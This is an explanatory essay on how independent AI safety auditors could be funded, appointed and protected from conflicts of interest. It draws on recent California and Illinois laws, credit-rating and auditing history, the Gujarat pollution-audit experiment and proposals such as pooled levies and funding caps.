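Anthropic and OpenAI settled their assessors' rights one contract at a time, and the rights varied a great deal. A law could set the same terms for every company. In a design that several American legislatures have taken up, the state decides which safety outcomes it wants, for example that a model almost never helps anyone make a biological weapon. It licenses private organisations to check for those outcomes, and each developer chooses one and pays for its work. These organisations are licensed verifiers. (The laws and bills call them independent verification organisations, or IVOs.)

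### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield published the idea in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets" and revised it in 2023. They argued that legislators can decide how much risk the public should bear but lack the knowledge to turn that decision into technical rules, and that developers have the knowledge but also an interest in the result. Under their proposal, the government would set a risk target and require each developer to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target, and any that missed it could lose its licence.

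Suppose the target is for a model to give useful help with fewer than one in 100,000 requests to break into a network. One private regulator might pay hackers to attack the model before release, and another might read a sample of customers' logs every week. The government would accept either method as long as the rate stayed below the target.

This works best for harms that happen often enough to count. If a private regulator let the yearly chance of a catastrophe rise to 1 per cent, it would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years, and the government would have little reason to take away its licence.

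Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a weaker version in which developers could opt in and receive partial protection from lawsuits in return. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Fathom also left out the private regulator's power to impose meaningful penalties on a client. A verifier could refuse or withdraw its certificate, but it would risk losing the client's fees.

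The idea has spread quickly. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a US House bill introduced in July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach.

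### What California enacted

California passed two laws in September 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates the verifiers. Fathom sponsored the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood that summer.

The early drafts followed Fathom's plan closely. One would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later draft would only have created a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Lawmakers then removed the protection. The bill became law without it on 9 September, although AI Frontiers describes the bill as having failed.

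The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how AI auditors can apply to become verifiers, what they must show, and when they can lose the status. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether a verifier manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. A verifier may charge that company market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

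The law omits two parts of the original design. The agency doesn't have to set safety outcomes, and developers don't have to hire a verifier. The summer draft would have had a state commission write one standard for minimum compliance and another for unusually safe systems, but the final text only requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

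Assembly Bill 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates auditors more broadly (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" audits, which check the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors supply their qualifications, their methods and a description of up to 500 words, but they don't have to pass a test. The website must make clear that registration isn't an endorsement.

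The law forbids an audit if the auditor has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable fees for the audit don't count as such an interest, though Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. Staff can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but they can start the day after it ends. An earlier draft of the law would have made them wait a year. Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

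The auditor must list any gaps in its access, which is useful, but it gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it. The definition of a covered audit is also narrow. METR's investigation at OpenAI probably wouldn't count, because it was mainly about how agents behaved during a test. Some of the most important work on frontier models may therefore fall outside the registry's rules on conflicts of interest.

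### What Illinois enacted

Illinois made audits compulsory through its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315. The act covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 1 January 2028, they must hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The state keeps no list of approved auditors, so a developer can choose any firm with "demonstrated competence".

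The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid note-taking.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan has to cover models used only internally as well as released ones. But the developer chooses its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, so it could pass the audit by carefully following a weak plan. The Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits this only a little. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum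 when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Neither office has a clear right to the full version.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.006 per cent of that revenue. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

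| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates | A state designation for verifiers | A public registry of AI auditors | A yearly audit of large developers |
| Deadline or start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who may do the work | AI auditors that meet the agency's criteria | Anyone who registers | Any competent third party |
| Must developers use it? | No | No, but auditors must register | Yes |
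| Main conflict rule | No fee that depends on the result | No interest likely to impair independence | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result |
| Who receives the audit report | Not specified | The company | The company in full, the state and the public with redactions |

### What the November report would add

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both California laws and asked four experts to advise on stronger laws. Their report came out on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Its proposals would supply most of what the September laws lack. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

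Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would be a clear improvement on Illinois. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or expertise. The report also recommends that California consider assigning verifiers to developers itself. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes the aim as accurate risk assessments instead of "regulatory theater".

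The report recommends a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. This could work against that aim if the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, because it would be higher for a thorough audit than for a quick one and give developers another reason to prefer the quick one. A flat levy based on the developer's revenue would avoid this.

Hadfield was an obvious choice as one of the four advisers, but this means that one of the design's inventors advised on a report recommending it. The report doesn't simply repeat her proposal, since state assignment would depart from the original idea of letting developers choose. The report has no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly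 on legislation after taking office in January.

### Why critics expect leniency

Scholl argues that a market of verifiers would reward the lenient ones. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The developer picks the verifier.
2. Verifiers compete for clients.
3. A verifier wins business by being quick, cheap and unlikely to object.
4. If a lenient verdict contributes to a disaster, the punishment comes too late, and is too small, to change the verifier's behaviour.

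If all four hold, a verifier that demands more than the state's minimum will lose clients to one that doesn't.

The first two premises are features of the design, and they also describe Illinois's law. Some testimony supports the third. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, and Bauer-Kahan has heard much the same from evaluators. But the third premise doesn't hold in every market. Scholl acknowledges that people who buy buildings want strict fire codes because they don't want theirs to burn down. A hospital might likewise prefer an AI system with a demanding verifier. Scholl expects some other AI buyers to be attracted by light checks, since the risks don't fall entirely on them.

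An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. A verifier worth $200 million finds a weakness in a client's model. Reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, and the client's future fees are worth $30 million, so reporting costs the verifier $6 million on average. Leaving it out adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the verifier, which costs it $2 million on average. The verifier is therefore better off staying silent, even if the disaster would cost the public $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it has. If the bankruptcy would come ten years later and the owners discount the future at 10 per cent a year, the average cost of silence falls to about $0.8 million.

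### Credit rating agencies before 2008

The precedent critics cite most often is the credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that couldn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could try another. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

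The downgrades show that the ratings were badly wrong, but they don't show that fees were the reason. The agencies also misjudged how far house prices could fall, and an honest mistake would have led to downgrades too. Other research separates the two explanations better.

There is good evidence that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the change, and that the gap disappeared afterwards. Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fees were higher or the bonds were weaker.

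Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, securities built out of other debts, and found that a leading rating agency often rated a larger share of a deal AAA than its own model supported. The deals with the worst model results received the largest adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. In a second study, with Nickerson, they found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, almost exactly as the third premise predicts.

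It's less clear that more competition makes ratings worse in general. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, a third agency, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no such effect after accounting for differences between industries.

The fourth premise holds up well for the rating agencies. In 2015, Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its pre-crisis ratings, and in 2017 Moody's paid about $864 million. Both still lead the market. AI verifiers could be even harder to catch, because unpaid loans eventually expose a bad rating, while a dangerously flawed model may go years without causing a disaster.

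### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The history of company auditing is more mixed. Enron, an American energy company, hid its debts for years before it collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's clients left once the scandal broke, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

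So an auditor that loses its reputation can collapse within months, which counts against the claim that punishment is always slow and small. The threat of collapse still didn't keep Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

Eisenberg and Macey (2004) tested whether Andersen was unusually bad by examining how often about 1,000 large companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. They found no significant difference between Andersen's clients and those of other large audit firms. Either Andersen was no more lenient than its competitors, or all of them were lenient. Comparing the firms can't show which is true, because all of them were paid by their clients.

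DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no evidence that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. Auditors may have resisted pressure from clients better than rating agencies did because investors could sue auditors, whereas American courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech. An experiment that changed how pollution auditors in India were paid gives more direct evidence that who pays auditors can change what they report.

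### Could a state make leniency expensive?

Defenders of licensed verifiers reply that a lenient one could lose its licence. In the invented example, that threat adds little deterrence if the state learns of the omission only after a disaster, because the verifier is already bankrupt. It deters much more if the state repeats some of the tests. If officials rechecked one assessment in ten and always found the weakness, the verifier's chance of losing everything would rise from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. Staying silent would then cost it $22 million on average, far more than reporting the weakness. Neither California law requires the agency to do such checks.

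The state also has to be willing to revoke a licence. After Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained, and Scholl says governments have since deliberately avoided destroying another. Connecticut, with at most five verifiers, could face the same problem.

Liability is another possible deterrent, but past penalties have sometimes been tiny. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000, according to Scholl. By dropping the legal shield, California removed one reason for developers to look for an easy certificate, but it also removed one of the main reasons to get a certificate at all, and developers can go without one because the scheme is voluntary.

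Reputation gives verifiers a reason to do good work only if outsiders can see that work. Illinois's published reports will help, even with redactions, and California could add a similar publication requirement to AB 1405.

The most direct solution is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study a system for assigning rating agencies to securities, but the SEC never introduced one. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That is a real drawback, but assignment doesn't have to be random. The state could plant hidden flaws in test models and give more work to the verifiers that find them, so that verifiers would still compete on skill.

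### Making insurers check

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would examine them before setting premiums. If an insurer covers $1 billion of damage and estimates a 1 per cent yearly chance of a claim for the full amount, its expected loss is $10 million a year. If it has missed a flaw that raises the chance to 3 per cent, its expected loss is $30 million and the premium is far too low. The insurer therefore has its own reason to examine developers carefully, which a verifier paid by the client lacks.

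Having money at stake doesn't guarantee that insurers will judge risk well. Before 2008 the insurer AIG sold protection on top-rated mortgage securities, and it needed a government rescue when they failed. AI insurers would have almost no past catastrophes to base their prices on, and the worst losses could exceed what any insurer can pay. American nuclear plants have to carry private insurance, but federal law caps the industry's liability for an accident, so the public bears some of the risk. Insurers also have no particular reason to publish what they find, so the public might see a developer's premium rise without learning why.

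### An industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one central body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry funds FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

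If a single body did all the verification, no company could shop for a lenient verifier or take its fees elsewhere. Companies could still jointly pressure the body through its budget or its board. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues note concerns that the public members' interests can drift away from the public's. Nguyen and colleagues would use only non-industry money to pay for writing safety standards, let companies fund shared testing tools, and leave the tests to institutions with a record of public-interest work. Companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

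FINRA's record is mixed. It publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used to find that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found new ones in the industry within a year. An AI body might find it hard to be as open as FINRA, because some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish in full. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing the ratings, giving the companies confidential findings, and classifying the details of dangerous abilities.

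Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a body modeled on FINRA. The White House accord in September did not create one.

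## Who pays, who appoints and who can block publication: the safeguards compared

Each of the seven kinds of body depends on others for its money, people, evidence or freedom to publish. The table shows who they are in each case.

| Case | Mandate | Who pays | Who appoints and removes | Source of access | Control over publication | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Its parent think tank | A UK government fund, for the prototype | The think tank | Public posts on X | The think tank (grant terms unpublished) | None |
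| METR's investigations | An agreement with each company | Donors, plus free credits from companies | METR | The company's consent | METR, after the company's redactions | None |
| UN scientific panel | A General Assembly resolution | The UN, governments and a foundation | The Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints | Published research and disclosures | The panel, with no government veto in the resolution | None |
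| UK and US institutes | Administrative decisions | Taxpayers | The government | Voluntary agreements | The government, which halted US model assessments | None |
| European AI Office | The AI Act | The EU budget | The European Commission | Legal demand | The Commission, which must protect business secrets | Information, access, changes and fines |
| Embedded assessors | A contract | Varies (Anthropic pays Accenture) | The company picks the organisation and sometimes approves individuals | The contract | From limited redactions to full company approval | None |
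| Auditors under California and Illinois law | State law and a contract | The developer | The developer, though California can end a verifier's status | Illinois law, or the contract in California | Developers must publish a redacted copy in Illinois, but not in California | None |

### One dependence for another

METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, but it needs their consent to see anything that isn't public. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the evidence, but the developer will choose and pay the auditor. The Observatory needs neither fees nor consent from companies, but it can use only what people post. The UK and US institutes are publicly funded, so their budgets can be cut by their own governments but not by companies.

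The European AI Office is the least dependent on the companies, because it has public funding and can demand access, but it is part of a political body. None of the organisations in the table has all three of secure funding, irrevocable access and freedom to publish without company or government control.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA's stricter test of independence. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check any software that could kill astronauts, because independence in only one of these respects is not enough. METR meets all three conditions fairly well, but a company can still end its visit. NASA's rule assumes the checkers can see the software, so a version for AI would need a fourth condition, guaranteed access.

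### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that different arrangements can change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

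Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed one of these private audits in two heavily polluted regions. In each region they put a random half of the plants into the new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

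- Each plant had to use an auditor chosen for it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not the dates.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by the back-checks.

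Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than the researchers thought a proper one would cost, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, made most of the reductions.

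Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. The same people reported more honestly when they had an incentive to, so the improvement didn't come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The flat fee was also above the market rate, which gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect in the second year, but that evidence isn't from a randomized comparison. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that a pooled fund alone makes auditors honest, because the fund was combined with random assignment of auditors and checks on their work.

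The researchers caution that their result may not apply to other sectors, and an AI audit can be harder to check than a reading of factory emissions. A second agency can measure the same chimney two weeks later, and some AI tests can be repeated in the same way. If an auditor reports that a model gave useful help with three out of 1,000 requests to break into a network, another team can send the same requests, provided the company hasn't changed the model. But no instrument can check a conclusion such as "managers take safety warnings seriously".

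There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. In an industry with six large developers, rechecking 20 per cent of yearly audits would mean about one repeat audit a year. Rechecking a fifth of the tests in every audit would be better, because every auditor would then expect to have some work checked. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and the plants presumably cleaned up because they expected it to act on honest reports. An AI company might have less to fear from a monitor's honest report.

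The failure of the old system may be the easier lesson to apply to AI. Gujarat already had qualified auditors, limited how long they could work for the same client and threatened to revoke their certificates, yet nearly three in ten audits were still false. Several proposals for AI rely on much the same measures.

### Four levels of assurance

How independent an auditor needs to be may depend on how much confidence people want to place in the audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four "AI Assurance Levels" on this basis, with stricter rules at each level. The cost figures are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

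| Level | Typical length | What the audit can detect | Independence required | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Glaring problems | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Negligence and selective use of favourable results | Waiting periods between jobs, income from several clients, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
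| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment | Payment from a source other than the company, and an oversight body that reads unredacted reports | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the first level the highest in existing practice and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. METR's placement at Anthropic in the autumn has some features of the third level, including broad access and no fee, but Anthropic withholds its models' architecture. Accenture can't reach the third level however much access it gets, because Anthropic pays it.

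This scheme is weakest at its lowest level. First-level auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and face the lightest rules on independence, so they have a reason to miss problems and little chance of finding them. The low cost of these audits is a fair defence of this arrangement where no fund exists, since nobody would build a funding system for a single three-week test. A fund that already existed could pay for short audits as easily as for long ones.

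Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from payment by the audited company, and called for progress by the end of 2026. They list insurers, pools run by regulators, business customers and industry levies as possible sources of funding, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, though the stricter rules would bind those organisations too.

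### AEF-1, a standard by the evaluators

METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, is meant as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues describe it as requiring that payment not depend on the result, that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest (including financial dependence on the company), and that they be free to choose their own methods.

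The last rule matters because a company that picks the test can get a favourable result even from an honest evaluator. For example, it could ask the evaluator to test whether a model refuses direct requests for malware when the model's real weakness is requests split into harmless-looking parts.

The rule on payment is necessary but weak, because an evaluator who gets the same fee for any verdict may still expect to be hired again only if the verdict is favourable, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. AEF-1 also can't make a company agree to good terms. SecureBio helped found the forum and still accepted a contract that lets Anthropic block its review, perhaps because the alternative was no access at all. If all the leading evaluators refused such terms, companies would have a harder time finding someone who accepted them.

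### Pooled levies

Under a pooled levy, companies pay into a fund, which chooses and pays the assessors. A company that dislikes a report can't give the next contract to a more lenient assessor. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

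The levy may miss companies that rent their computers, because much of the rent may not count as capital spending. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A levy on all spending on computing power, rented or owned, would treat companies more equally.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. That would be quick, but the companies would then help write the fund's founding rules. The industry is more cautious. The Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company wide discretion over whether to use one.

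### The 20 per cent cap

Rosenbacke and colleagues go further in a term sheet from October 2026, which they offer for discussion. It describes a small independent body that would judge how AI companies, and the funds that invest in them, answer three questions in public: who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. The body would inspect no models. Laboratories and asset owners, such as pension funds, would finance it through a levy, and no contributor could supply more than 20 per cent of the money. (Three of the paper's authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, as they disclose.)

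A 20 per cent cap on each contributor's share of funding requires at least five contributors, and five can meet it only if they all pay the same amount. If one leaves, the other four each provide 25 per cent. Changing the amounts can't fix this, because four shares always average 25 per cent. The body would have to find a new contributor or break its own rule.

| Equal contributors | Share of each | Share of each after one leaves | Still within the cap? |
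|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 25% | No |
| 6 | 16.7% | 20% | Yes, exactly |
| 8 | 12.5% | 14.3% | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | 11.1% | Yes |

The cap on each contributor's share is awkward in an industry with so few large developers. Six companies signed the White House accord in September. If those six funded the body equally, it could lose one and stay within the cap, but a second departure would put it in breach. Each of the remaining five would therefore have more influence than its 20 per cent share suggests, because its departure would cause that breach as well as cut the budget by a fifth. The term sheet requires two years of committed funding before the first judgement, so the body would have time to look for a replacement, but it might not find one.

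The cap also clashes with a levy based on spending. Suppose five companies owe $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million under a formula like Koivula and Tlaie's. The fund has $150 million, a third of it from the largest company. If the smallest can't pay more than it owes, each company must pay exactly $10 million to respect the cap, which shrinks the fund to $50 million.

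Including asset owners would make it much easier to raise the budget within the cap, and that seems the best reason to include them. But a pension fund with large holdings in AI companies shares some of those companies' interests. The cap also applies only to individual contributors, so five developers could supply the entire budget without breaking it. A second limit, on the combined share of developers and their largest shareholders, would prevent that.

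A compulsory levy would remove much of the problem. Banks can't stop paying their supervisor when they dislike its findings, so it matters less how much of its funding comes from any one bank. A levy for AI would require a law.

Public auditors may suit an industry this concentrated better than private ones would. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft and for cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe and a few companies dominate. They did not test whether this arrangement works. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models and that private firms do much of the rest under public oversight.

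### Limits on income from one client

Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of their yearly fees. If all its clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least seven to stay under 15 per cent and ten to stay within 10 per cent. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get 16.7 per cent from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work to reduce each client's share of their fees.

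Accenture is large enough to pass this test easily, but a small nonprofit whose only tie to Anthropic was its first big contract would fail it. The limit would be more useful if it applied to the unit that does the audit (Faculty, in Accenture's case) and counted joint ventures and sales partnerships as well as audit fees.

### Shares and later jobs

An auditor who owns $2 million of a company's shares loses $100,000 if a critical report lowers the share price by 5 per cent. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many capable assessors used to work at AI companies and may be unable to sell their shares for some time. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees could still do narrow technical work under a lead auditor.

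The lead auditor could then become a front for a team of shareholders, a risk that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings by name, a practice that has improved the quality of financial audits. The ban on owning shares in the audited company should also cover shares in its competitors, because an auditor with a large holding in OpenAI could profit from a harsh report on Anthropic.

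Bans on later employment stop a company from rewarding an auditor with a job after the audit. California's law has no such ban once the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited, and another before people who leave a company can lead an audit of it.

A long wait would make it harder to recruit auditors from a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time at organisations that specialise in assessing the safety of frontier AI. Some of them would probably refuse an audit job if it barred them from working for the largest employers for a year. Paying them during the wait would help, but two people on $300,000 each would cost as much as an audit at the first level. A year's wait for lead auditors and a shorter one for specialists seems a reasonable compromise.

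### Fixed terms and rotation

Members of the body proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. This would protect them well from companies and governments, which could only wait for the members' terms to end if they disliked a judgement. CAISI's directors had no such protection.

The rule protects members less from their colleagues. On a board of five, three allies could vote out the two members who disagree with them, one after the other. Requiring a serious, published reason for each removal would make that much harder. The term sheet also does not specify who appoints members or whether they can serve again. A member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it, so a single, longer term would be safer.

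Koivula and Tlaie would apply the same idea to assessors by rotating them after a set period with one company, before the relationship becomes too comfortable. This conflicts with the third assurance level, where the lead auditor stays for several years because a frontier company takes a long time to understand. Companies have resisted rotation in finance too. After Enron, according to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the American securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but the reform law didn't adopt it. For AI, an organisation could stay at a company while rotating its individual staff, which would keep most of its knowledge of the company and end some of the close relationships.

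### Guaranteed access

The rules on money and jobs don't help an assessor whom the company has stopped inviting. Even an invited evaluator can't examine how a model was trained if they can only send it prompts, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes the broader point that access shapes an evaluator's entire method.

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers of models with systemic risk to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But the Code binds only companies that sign it, and Brundage and colleagues note that the duty to have an outside evaluation depends on finding a qualified evaluator. The Code also doesn't guarantee access for any particular evaluator, so a company can avoid one who has criticised it.

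When a company refuses to show its financial auditors evidence, they can qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and investors notice. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to respond similarly, by drawing an adverse inference when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. If Anthropic claimed that it monitors all its internal agents and then refused to show an auditor the monitoring records, the auditor would treat the claim as unsupported. This needs no new law, but it works only if the auditor can publish the refusal.

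### The right to publish, and to explain the gaps

The term sheet sensibly requires the body to show the company its judgement before publication and to print the company's unedited reply beside it. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have set opportunities to correct errors and to have their objections recorded. A printed reply has an advantage over private negotiation, because readers can see the original passage beside the objection and judge for themselves. METR, for example, changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI commented on its draft, and readers can't tell which of those comments were corrections and which were complaints.

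The term sheet also bars funders from seeing a judgement before publication, unless they are the organisation being judged. That exception weakens the rule, because the likely funders are the same laboratories and asset owners that the body would judge. The rule would still stop OpenAI from reading the judgement on Google early, but OpenAI would always get an advance copy of its own. A firm deadline for replies would stop it from using that copy to delay publication.

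These rights protect a body only from companies. A government institute such as CAISI would also need a legal duty to publish within, say, 90 days.

Some redactions are necessary, as with instructions for making a weapon, so what matters in practice is what readers learn about them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to keep decision records, and propose that anything left out of the public summary have a stated reason and a stated period. The same rule would suit reports by outside assessors. Readers could learn from a note, for example, that a company removed two pages on training methods as commercially sensitive until November 2028, and that one of the main conclusions depends on them. METR already explains how redactions affect its conclusions where it can, but an expiry date would be a useful addition because trade secrets in AI soon lose their value, and later readers could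 then check METR's judgement.

A second reader is the better safeguard for evidence that has to stay secret. At the third assurance level, an oversight body receives the full report and can also inspect the audit. METR's report on Anthropic was redacted, and no second reader of this kind received the full version.

Readers also need to know what a test was for. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed an evaluation, which risks it addresses and which contexts the results apply to. A company that omits this information can publish a narrow test in full and still give a misleading impression of how safe its model is.

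### What no funding rule removes

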